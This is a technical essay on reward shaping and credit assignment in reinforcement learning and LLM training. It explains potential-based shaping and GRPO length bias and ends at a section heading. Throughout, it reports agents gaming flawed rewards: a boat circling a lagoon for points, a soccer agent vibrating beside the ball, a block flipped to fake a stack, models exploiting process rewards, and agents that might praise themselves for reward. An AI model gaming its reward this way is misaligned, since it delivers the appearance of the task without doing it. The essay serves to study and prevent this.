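Approval from an overseer, as in MONA, is an elaborate way to reward an agent before the outcome of a task is clear. More often, designers write a rule to reward something measurable that tends to come before success. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out that a reward that exactly matches the true measure of a task is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and can be hard to learn from. Experts therefore often replace it with a denser reward, typically designed by ad hoc trial and error.

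This practice is called reward shaping, a name that comes from psychology. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, picking them up, and finally bringing them. The trainer can stop rewarding the early steps once the dog has learned them, but a programmed reward rule usually stays the same, so an agent that finds a way to repeat an early step can collect its reward indefinitely.

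### Four agents and their rewards

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal a kilometre away. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their description, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

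Suppose the reward was one point for each metre of progress, with no penalty for moving away. A circle with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres further away, so each lap earns 60 points. But a lap is about 188 metres long, and riding that distance straight towards the goal would have earned 188 points. The reward therefore explains why circling earned points, but not why the agent preferred it to riding straight at the goal. Parr suggests that circling can be the best policy if turning towards the goal involves a risk, presumably of falling over. Alternatively, the agent may not have learned to steer well enough.

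The balancing task is a useful comparison because its only signal was a punishment for falling. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), points out that it is very hard to tell which of several turns of the handlebars caused a fall. The agents still learned to stay upright for 1,000 seconds, after about 500 falls on average. The late signal made learning slow, but Randløv reports no strange behaviour resulting from it. However, any route counted as a success if the bicycle stayed upright, so a wrong objective would have been hard to notice.

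*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which introduced the standard remedy for such problems, describes a soccer agent that was supposed to help win matches. Its designers added a reward for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

Parr notes that the two rewards are hard to balance. Suppose a goal is worth 1 point and a touch of the ball 0.01. An agent that touches the ball at every second step of a 1,000-step match earns 5 points, the same as for five goals. Cutting the touch reward to 0.001 reduces this total to half a point, but each touch then gives an agent early in training much less guidance.

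OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. Most people would understand the goal of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

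In 2017, Popov and colleagues described a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead, which is much easier than stacking it. If the two blocks are equally tall, flipping raises the underside to the same height as stacking, so a reward based only on this height would be the same for both. DeepMind (2020) includes this case in a post about agents that satisfy the letter of a task without achieving its purpose.

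### Extra reward that cancels out around a loop

Klassen illustrates the problem in the bicycle case with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and every other move loses 1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each of the three forward moves between positions. Each of these moves now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting or a time limit, it can earn more by repeating this than by reaching the goal.

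With discounting, the best policy depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 points from the first position, while going straight to the goal is worth about 103. At γ = 0.999, the figures are about 501 and 106. The same flawed reward changes the best policy only when the agent gives enough weight to later rewards. This matches the MONA experiments, where a longer horizon let agents learn to exploit a flawed reward.

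Ng and colleagues showed how to add reward without changing the best policy. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that says how promising it is. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives the extra reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels out:

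$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the extra reward adds up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. With γ = 1, the extra reward over any loop is zero, because the loop ends in the state where it began. In Klassen's example, a potential that rises by 3 with each position adds 3 points for a move forward and subtracts 3 for a move back. Going forward and back therefore still loses 2 points in total, as it did without the extra reward. For the real bicycle, the corresponding potential is minus the distance to the goal, so on each lap the agent would gain 60 points as it approached the goal and lose 60 as it moved away.

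The proof uses the optimal action value Q*(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \right]$$

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(s,a,s') + F(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \big( Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s') \big) \right]$$

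This is the Bellman equation for the task with the extra reward, so the optimal action value in that task is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state, subtracting it doesn't change the ranking of the actions. Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the extra reward is also nearly optimal without it.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. Such a reward can still be harmless in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the best policies. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* mention a later extension by Devlin and Kudenko to potentials that change over time, which would cover adjustments a designer makes to the potential during training.

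For the soccer player, the potential could be 1 while it has the ball and 0 otherwise. It would gain a point for winning the ball and lose one for giving it up, so vibrating would gain it nothing. But the method only preserves the best policy under the designer's original reward. If that reward is the CoastRunners score, the best policy after shaping is still to collect targets in the lagoon. Likewise, a potential based on the height of the red block would help only if the designer also rewarded a completed stack.

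### What the theorem leaves open

A real agent learns from limited experience and may never find the best policy. Suppose the designer of the keys and chests maze sets the potential at 0.1 for each key the agent holds and at zero when the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives 0.099 when it picks up a key. It then loses 0.001 at every step while it holds the key, and 0.1 when it uses the key or the episode ends. If the agent never uses a key, the discounted gains and losses from that key cancel exactly.

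However, the gain comes at once, while the losses are spread over the rest of the episode. If the critic's estimates all start at zero and λ is 0.95, generalised advantage estimation initially assigns a credit of about +0.08 to picking up a useless key in a long episode. The correct credit is zero, and the error disappears only once the critic has learned about the later losses. An intermediate reward that is harmless in theory can therefore still lead to misplaced credit early in training.

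Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of extra reward makes the same updates as one that gets no extra reward but starts with action values based on the potential. A poor potential therefore acts like inaccurate starting values, similar to the critic's outdated estimate in the maze with the rusted locks. Parr notes that a poor potential can slow learning and waste exploration, though the best policy stays the same. An agent that stops training early may keep some of the initial error.

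Designers can also lose the guarantee by departing slightly from the formula. Parr says they sometimes leave out the discount factor and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the added reward. If the agent itself discounts at 0.99, gaining a point and giving it back 50 steps later is worth about 0.4 points, so the agent can again gain reward by going in loops. A potential that is not zero at the end of an episode causes a different problem. If it measures closeness to the goal, a bicycle that falls over near the goal receives more reward than one that falls over far away.

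The theorem also doesn't cover how the agent generalises. In CoinRun, running right and going to the coin were equally good in the ordinary training levels. A potential based on progress through the level would keep both policies optimal, but it would also reward the agent immediately for every move to the right. This might make the agent even more likely to ignore a coin that has moved. The same concern applies to rewards for the individual steps of a language model's work, and to human raters who reward signs of progress.

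### What the cases show about delay

All four cases involve a substitute reward. The boat is the clearest example, because OpenAI reports that circling earned a higher score than was possible by completing the course normally. Credit assignment therefore worked well enough to find a higher-scoring strategy. Touching the ball and flipping the block also earned the rewards the designers had chosen. The bicycle is less clear, since it would have earned more by riding straight, at least until it neared the goal. Circling earned positive reward, but something else, perhaps the risk of falling or incomplete learning, must have kept the bicycle near its starting point.

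Delay contributed to some of these failures, mainly by influencing what the designers chose to reward. Rewarding progress or touching the ball makes sense when a goal is far away or rarely scored. But in CoastRunners, OpenAI used the game's existing score because it assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The same failure could have happened in a race so short that a reward for finishing would have been prompt and frequent.

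One clear case report is enough to show that a failure is possible, but case reports can't show how common it is. DeepMind's post draws on a collection of about 60 examples, but people add examples to such a list because something went wrong. Nobody collects the intermediate rewards that worked, so the share that fail is unknown. The reports also can't identify delay as a cause, because they don't compare the same task and intermediate reward under different waits for the true reward.

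The case reports also leave the learned objective uncertain, because they describe only what each agent did in the task it trained on. The boat may have been pursuing points, targets in general, or only those three targets. A researcher could narrow this down by moving the targets, or by leaving them on the course but making them worth no points.

Details also change as people retell these cases. Parr's slides say the bicycle's extra reward was for balancing, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that they rewarded driving towards the goal. DeepMind describes the points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, but OpenAI's original post says they were the game's own scoring system. Someone who relied on DeepMind's description would wrongly count CoastRunners as a failed attempt to fix a sparse reward.

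## Experiments with language models rewarded only at the end

A language model solving a mathematics problem may write several thousand tokens (words or parts of words) and then earn a single point if its final answer is right. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program can check the answer. The reward is late and sparse, but it is much closer to what the designer wants than points for touching a ball. If the model still picks up an unwanted habit, an added intermediate reward cannot be the cause.

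### One score for thousands of tokens

Each token is an action, and the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. A critic could estimate the value of each state, but for a large language model the critic would be another large network that costs a lot to train. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a comparison between answers. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and if R_i is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

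$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two are right and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If a right answer contains a false step that didn't affect the result, the update makes that step more likely. It also makes the sound steps in the six wrong answers less likely.

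Much of this cancels out over many answers, as it does with whole-episode returns in a maze. Suppose a false step cuts the chance of a right answer from 25% to 10%. Its average credit is then 0.1 × 1.73 − 0.9 × 0.58, or about −0.35, so training suppresses it. But if the false step leaves the chance at 25%, its average credit is zero however many answers the model writes, because the reward does not penalise the step itself.

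Groups in which every answer earns the same reward contribute nothing to the policy update, because all their advantages are zero. If the model solves a problem only 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight answers will contain no correct one.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that rewarding only the final output also changes the reasoning, because the reasoning gets the same credit as the answer that follows it.

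### Right answers with faulty reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment that measured how often a model reaches the right answer through a false step. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. For outcome supervision, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it to imitate those with the right final answer, and repeated this for several rounds. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Human raters then looked for mistakes in solutions whose final answer was right.

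| Training | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome supervision only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions, then outcome supervision | 20.2% | 12.1% |

The first two models were almost equally accurate, but the one with only outcome supervision had more faulty reasoning. The ratings were noisy. The outcome-supervised model's rate of faulty reasoning was 7.9% counting only mistakes that both raters saw, and 31.7% counting mistakes that either rater saw. For the model that imitated people, the rates were 4.8% and 18.0%.

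Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that the outcome reward taught the model to reason badly. The first model had seen only five worked solutions, and there is no rating of its reasoning before training, so the training may have improved it. In the third row of the table, which is more informative, adding outcome supervision to a model that had already imitated human solutions made its answers more accurate but left its reasoning about as faulty. This fits the calculation above, in which a false step that doesn't affect the answer gets no credit, positive or negative.

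Uesato and colleagues also found that outcomes contain more information about the steps than this kind of training uses. They trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. When they used it to choose which solutions the language model should imitate, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any labels for individual steps. In both cases the reward model also chose among the solutions at test time. Its predictions agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the outcomes it had trained on. The researchers found this somewhat surprising and caution that it may be specific to the dataset. It may be because a word problem rarely comes out right by luck, so a right answer is usually good evidence of sound steps. A right answer would be much weaker evidence in a task with yes-or-no answers.

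When raters find a false step, they identify a fault in the model's procedure but not the model's objective, since a model with a sloppy method may still reliably aim at the right answer.

### Why wrong answers grow longer

In the original version of GRPO, the update also divides each answer's contribution by its length. Leaving out a limit on the size of the change, answer i contributes an amount proportional to

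$$\frac{\hat{A}_i}{L_i} \sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where x is the question, L_i is the length of the answer in tokens, and y_{i,t} is its t-th token. In the example with eight answers, a wrong answer of 100 tokens has a penalty of 0.0058 on each token. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens has a penalty of only 0.00058 on each. Suppose the model has gone wrong and can either stop at token 100 or carry on to token 1,000. The token that ends the short answer gets ten times the penalty of the token that continues the long one, so training shifts probability towards carrying on. For right answers, the division has the opposite effect and favours brevity.

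Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and tested a version of the method without it. Their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with each method on competition mathematics problems, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Once the reward had nearly levelled off, they kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On separate test problems, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers and reasoned about as well as the one trained with GRPO.

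DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through this kind of training, wrote steadily longer answers as it trained, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was developing skills such as checking its own work. Liu and colleagues argue that part of the growth may come from the formula. They also checked five popular open-source programs for training language models with PPO, the method behind the CoinRun agents. All five divided by the length of the answer, although the published PPO formula does not.

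Later papers agree on the direction of the bias but not on its size. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained on right answers alone, as the explanation predicts. *R²PO* (2026) reports that, on 100 grade-school problems, the average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while right answers stayed at about 212. That increase is small, and some of it may be due to the model improving, since the problems it still gets wrong are harder and take longer to answer. This objection applies less to the comparison by Liu and colleagues, whose two models reached similar accuracy. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is minor in GRPO because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a related method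 that weights and clips whole answers instead of single tokens.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much the model learns from each question, though not which answers count as right. If only one answer in eight is right, its advantage is about +2.65, but if four are right, each has an advantage of +1. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, and the textbook-style account in *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats it and the length bias as two defects of the same formula.

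The length bias is a case of misplaced credit. The reward was correct, and replacing the biased credit with an unbiased estimate largely removed the unwanted tendency, which distinguishes misplaced credit from the other two explanations. More data would not have helped, because the formula makes the same error every time. The model tends to ramble when it is wrong, but nobody has shown that it pursues length as a goal. The delay in the reward is not the cause. Liu and colleagues note that their analysis also applies when each step has its own reward, so a designer could make the same mistake with immediate feedback.

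### Better scores from random rewards

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models became substantially more accurate after training on random or even incorrect rewards, a result that *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) takes as its starting point. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three of these rewards. One is 1 or 0 at random, another is 1 only for wrong answers, and the third is 1 for answers that match the model's most common wrong answer. The improvement from random rewards is unexpected because, if the reward is a coin toss, a token is as likely to get positive credit as negative and its average credit is zero, so the model shouldn't learn anything.

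One proposed cause is that GRPO clips each update, which limits how far a single batch can move the probability of a token. Random pushes up and down would otherwise cancel on average, but clipping can keep them from cancelling exactly. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. A fall in entropy could raise the score without any information from the reward. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time and scatters the rest over many different wrong answers. If training makes it less varied, the most common answer, which here is the right one, might rise to 70%. On problems where the most common answer is wrong, the same change would lower accuracy. The paper warns that a model with low entropy can settle on poor solutions.

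A simpler explanation, according to critics, is that the models had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results in this field to data contamination, meaning that test questions were in the text the model first learned from. On this view, almost any further training might prompt the model to recall memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* identifies particular layers of the network that, in its account, switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what it sets out to explain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that none of its own training datasets appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but this reply depends on the list being complete and accurate.

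Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that some of the improvement under random rewards could also be recovery of an existing skill, though they did not test random rewards. Developers usually place a fixed text, called a template, around each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved an average of 38.2% of problems across five tests without a template, 26.5% with a template designed for the Qwen models, and almost none with the one used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In a smaller model of the same family, reinforcement learning then restored much of the accuracy lost by adding a template.

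Whichever explanation is right, a rising score is poor evidence that the reward taught the model the intended objective. A control run with random rewards would show how much of the improvement depended on the reward.

### Adding up the steps or taking the worst one

A process reward model scores each step of an answer, so feedback doesn't have to come only at the end. It works well for choosing the best of many finished answers, but has been harder to use in training. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that the difficulty comes from adding up the step scores.

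Suppose a model writes three steps, and the process reward model scores them 0.9, 0.9 and −1.0. The usual undiscounted return credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, which gives 0.8, −0.1 and −1.0. Cheng and colleagues instead give the lowest score in the answer to the worst step and every step before it, so all three steps get −1.0. Any steps after the worst one would get zero.

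| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The step scores sum to 0.8, so the answer looks fairly good even though its last step is badly wrong. The minimum is −1.0. If the model adds two more sensible-sounding steps that score 0.9 each, the sum rises to 2.6 but the minimum doesn't change. Potential-based shaping would also avoid this problem, because its extra rewards cancel out over an episode, whereas ordinary step scores accumulate.

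One of their training examples shows what the sum can teach. The model had to rotate a complex number about a point. It wrote three steps of preliminary thinking and then six steps of solution, some of them wrong. Under the sum, the first thinking step received a credit of +2.54, although the answer as a whole was wrong, while all six solution steps received negative credit. Repeated over many problems, this teaches the model to think and never solve anything. Under the minimum, all nine steps received slightly negative credit, and the first wrong step received the most. (In practice, the method uses a smooth approximation, which gives the lowest scores the most weight. For the three steps in the table, the weighted total is about −0.56.)

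Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models. Training collapsed almost from the start when they valued each reasoning step by the sum of the rewards from that step onward. When they used the minimum of those rewards instead, models that learned only from step scores reasoned about as well as models trained on final answers, in about 30% of the training steps. Adding right-or-wrong rewards for a tenth of the data improved results further, and the best model averaged 53.3% on five sets of mathematics problems.

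The minimum also has weaknesses. An answer that stops after the first two steps in the table has a minimum of 0.9, the same as a complete solution in which every step scores 0.9, and stopping avoids the risk of a bad third step. Cheng and colleagues list exploits that include answers with one step and answers with none, and they changed how they calculate the baseline to discourage one-step answers. With rewards for final answers, the program that checked answers sometimes accepted long, highly repetitive ones, which made training collapse within five updates.

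Cheng and colleagues describe their method as credit assignment, but the sum and the minimum also define different goals. A model that thinks without solving the problem has correctly learned to maximise the sum. Its failure is therefore like that of the soccer player that vibrated beside the ball, since both learned to collect a substitute reward.

The 2022 experiments on word problems also used step scores, without the same collapse. The model proposed 96 versions of each step, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score before moving on. Each step counted as a separate episode, as in MONA, so a step was not rewarded for leading to more high-scoring steps. Faulty reasoning fell to 3.8%. The reward model had learned from people who marked the first major mistake in a solution. Every later step then counted as incorrect, so adding sensible steps after a mistake could not make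 up for it.

### Step-level credit for agents

Credit assignment is harder for agents, which take many actions before the final score. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, an agent may take up to 50 steps to find an object, clean it and put it somewhere. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop and buys a product that fits a description. GRPO gives every action in a run the same advantage, so opening an empty cupboard gets as much credit as finding the object. Several papers from 2026 try to assign credit better without adding a critic.

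Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, adapted the hindsight ratio, which compares an action's probability given the outcome with its ordinary probability under the policy. They show the language model the successful outcome and score each action by the probability the model then gives it. The ordinary probability is hard to calculate when an action can be any piece of text, so they replace it with the average of these scores over the run. If three actions have scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, the average is 0.4 and the ratios are 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0. The first action gets extra credit on top of the usual GRPO advantage. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success rose from 77.6% to 91.4% in ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% in WebShop.

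This shortcut could give an action extra credit for being predictable, even if it didn't contribute to success. Suppose an agent begins 90% of its runs by looking around the room, whether or not the run succeeds. The original ratio would be 0.9/0.9 = 1, so looking around would get no extra credit. But if the average hindsight score in the run is 0.5, the shortcut gives a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid this by calculating the ratio from the chance of success before and after the action. Let Φ(s) be the probability that the agent will eventually succeed from state s. If each action always leads to the same next state s′, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, Bayes' rule gives

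$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

The ratio is 2 if finding the object raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, and 1 if looking around leaves the chance unchanged, even if the agent looks around habitually. The method estimates Φ by merging all the runs of a task into one graph of states, so it works best when different runs pass through the same states. Zhu and colleagues report success rates in ALFWorld up to 24.6 percentage points higher than GRPO's.

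A third approach uses the program that judged the outcome. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, note that such a program usually makes several checks but keeps only the final score. For a flight booking, it might check that the booking exists, the price is within the budget and the route is correct. Their method traces each check to the actions that changed or revealed the relevant fact, and corrects the credit for those actions only. Where the evidence is unclear, it makes no correction. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, success rose from 72.8% to 91.0% in ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 81.7% in WebShop. Li and colleagues caution that tracing a check to an action makes the action eligible for credit but does not prove that it caused the success.

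The size of these gains is less certain than it appears. Both Tan and colleagues and Li and colleagues compare against GRPO results identical to those in an earlier paper by Feng and colleagues. In another experiment, GRPO reached 83.6% in ALFWorld with the same 7-billion-parameter model, 6 points higher than the result Tan and colleagues used for comparison. Some of the reported improvement may therefore come from differences in training setup.

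*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a better-controlled test. Its method mixes credit for the whole run with credit for single steps, and relies more on the second when the agent's action was unusual for that agent. The method reached a 96.88% success rate in ALFWorld. When the researchers randomly shuffled the mixing weights among the steps of each run, success fell to 88.54%. The weights were the same, so the drop came from their placement. But the main result comes from a single trained model, at the point in training where it scored best, and another training run might give a different gap.

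### Success rates and unintended objectives

The main figures reported are all success rates. A higher success rate on household tasks could mean that the agent pursues the intended goal more reliably, or that it has learned a more efficient routine that fits the training houses.

*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the question of objectives, though only through a precaution. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of its progress, which gives it an intermediate reward of 0.1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −0.1 if negative. The method adds these rewards to the final reward, so every action in a run still shares a single total. With the intermediate rewards at full strength, a failed run with 30 positive assessments would earn 3.0, while a successful run of 10 actions, all assessed positively,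 would earn only 2.0.

Wang and colleagues recognise that this reward could divert the agent from the true objective, because it is not potential-based. They introduce it only after 40 training steps and withdraw it between steps 70 and 80. With the 7-billion-parameter model, success in ALFWorld rose from 83.6% to 95.3%. Most of the gain came from writing the assessments, since an agent that wrote them without being rewarded for it reached 92.2%. It is unclear from the success rates whether the reward taught the agent to praise itself. A simple way to find out would be to count positive assessments in failed runs before and after the withdrawal.

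A similar risk arises when an agent chooses which of its own actions deserve credit. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a search agent periodically summarises its work and cites the turns that supplied important evidence. Cited turns get extra credit if the run succeeds. The researchers warn that the agent could cite every turn, which would make the credit uniform again. They therefore compare runs on the same question, removing a turn's extra credit if failed runs cited a similar turn and increasing it if at least two successful runs and no failed runs did.

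Two successes are weak evidence that a cited search helped. If four of eight runs succeed and an irrelevant search is cited in exactly two of the eight, the chance that both are successes is 4/8 × 3/7, or about 21%. The method outperformed the best alternative by 8.5 points with a smaller model and 5.6 points with a larger one, on a test of 83 questions, so the differences amount to about seven and five questions. Yin and colleagues also found that the citations picked out actions related to the correct answer. Unlike the success rate, this check tests the quality of the credit, but not what the agent would pursue under changed conditions.

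*R²PO* reports an unintended behaviour in a test with a deliberately flawed reward. The GRPO model made formatting errors in 0.875% of its answers, while the model trained with the new method made none. The flaw had nothing to do with the reward arriving late.

Evaluating each step instead of the outcome would not necessarily fill the gap. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and finds that researchers increasingly use step-level signals both to train and to evaluate agents. It warns that training and evaluation may then rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If an agent searching for an object is rewarded in training for checking every cupboard, an evaluation that counts checked cupboards as progress will rate it highly. To test whether the agent has learned to find the object or to check cupboards, a researcher could put the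 object in plain view and see whether the agent still opens the cupboards first.

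## Experiments with people who give live feedback

A person can also supply the reward directly, by watching an agent act and pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. This feedback is fairly frequent and only slightly delayed, but the agent keeps acting while the trainer reacts. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds takes 6 to 24 actions in that time.

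### Spreading a key press over recent actions

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) handles this delay by assuming a distribution of reaction times. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes its three parts. The first divides the feedback from each key press among the agent's recent actions. The second learns from these shares to predict the trainer's feedback for any action in any state. The third chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback.

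Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, weight each action by the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. If the action lasted from time t₁ to time t₂ and the key press came at time T, the weight is

$$w = \int_{T - t_2}^{T - t_1} p(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Here p(τ) is the probability density of the reaction time τ. Suppose it is uniform between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, each action lasts 0.2 seconds, and the trainer presses a key one second after the first action starts. The second, third and fourth actions each get a weight of one third. The first action is too old to count, and the fifth is too recent for the trainer to have reacted to it. If each action lasted 33 milliseconds, about 18 actions would share the weight.

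The trainer was probably responding to only a few of those 18. If the agent's behaviour varies enough, the undeserved shares average out over many key presses, as credit for detours does in a maze. But if a trainer always reacts more slowly than the designer assumed, the credit regularly goes to whatever the agent did just after the action the trainer meant. Knox and Stone assumed delays of 0.15 to 0.4 seconds in one study, while Warnell and colleagues assumed 0.2 to 4 seconds. Even with the wider range, 15 minutes of feedback was enough to train an agent that played the Atari game Bowling better than people do.

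### Why TAMER looks only one step ahead

TAMER sets the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent considers only the feedback it expects for its next action. The reasoning is that the trainer's feedback already takes the action's future consequences into account. For example, a trainer may press "good" when an agent turns towards a key because they can see that the key will open a chest. Adding the feedback for later actions to that feedback would count the same consequences again. The overseer's approval in MONA also takes an action's future consequences into account.

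Learning is much simpler when the agent only has to predict feedback, but the trainer then has to teach every part of the behaviour. A far-sighted agent could instead learn from a reward that only identifies the goal, and might find a better route than the trainer knew.

Other designers had let their agents look further ahead, with discount factors from 0.7 to 0.99. Even at 0.99, a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its value, because each step in that study lasted 5 milliseconds and the reward was therefore 200 steps away.

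### Praise and endless loops

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone asked which discount factor produces the behaviour a trainer is trying to teach. They first noted that in earlier data, 45 of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car gave more positive than negative feedback in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game, yet their trainers gave them mostly positive feedback.

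Such generosity is harmless if the agent looks only one step ahead. Suppose, though, that an agent can walk in a loop where the feedback averages +0.5 a step, because the trainer praises it for heading the right way and seldom punishes it for turning back. With γ = 0.99, walking round this loop forever is worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times 0.5 = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.99} = 50$$

(The 2012 paper misprints this sum as 100, which the 2014 article corrects.) Reaching the goal ends the episode and the praise. When the loop passes right next to the goal, the feedback for the final step would have to be worth more than 50 to make finishing the better choice, or more than 5 with γ = 0.9. Without discounting, the loop has infinite value, so no amount of praise for finishing is enough.

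Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. It resembles the case of the bicycle that circled its starting point, except that no designer wrote a faulty rule. The trainer judges single actions, and the algorithm adds up those judgements as if they were rewards. This is a substitute reward, one of the three routes to a wrong objective.

They tested the prediction on mountain car, a task in which a simulated car must drive back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. They took models of the feedback from 19 people who had trained TAMER agents, and used each model as the reward for new agents with 15 different discount factors. Each agent practised for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps.

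At γ = 1, the agents trained on each of the 19 models ended up failing to reach the goal within 400 steps, the worst possible performance. At γ = 0.99, this happened with 18 of the 19 models. The agents at γ = 1 had done well early in training before they deteriorated. With every model, they collected more predicted human reward per episode than the agents at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and all five were going in circles.

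The discount factor caused the difference, because it was the only thing that changed for each feedback model. The agents had also become better at earning what their training rewarded, so neither slow learning nor misplaced credit explains the failure. But the trainers had originally taught agents with γ = 0, and they might have given different feedback if they had seen a far-sighted agent start to loop.

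### Trainers who can respond to the loops

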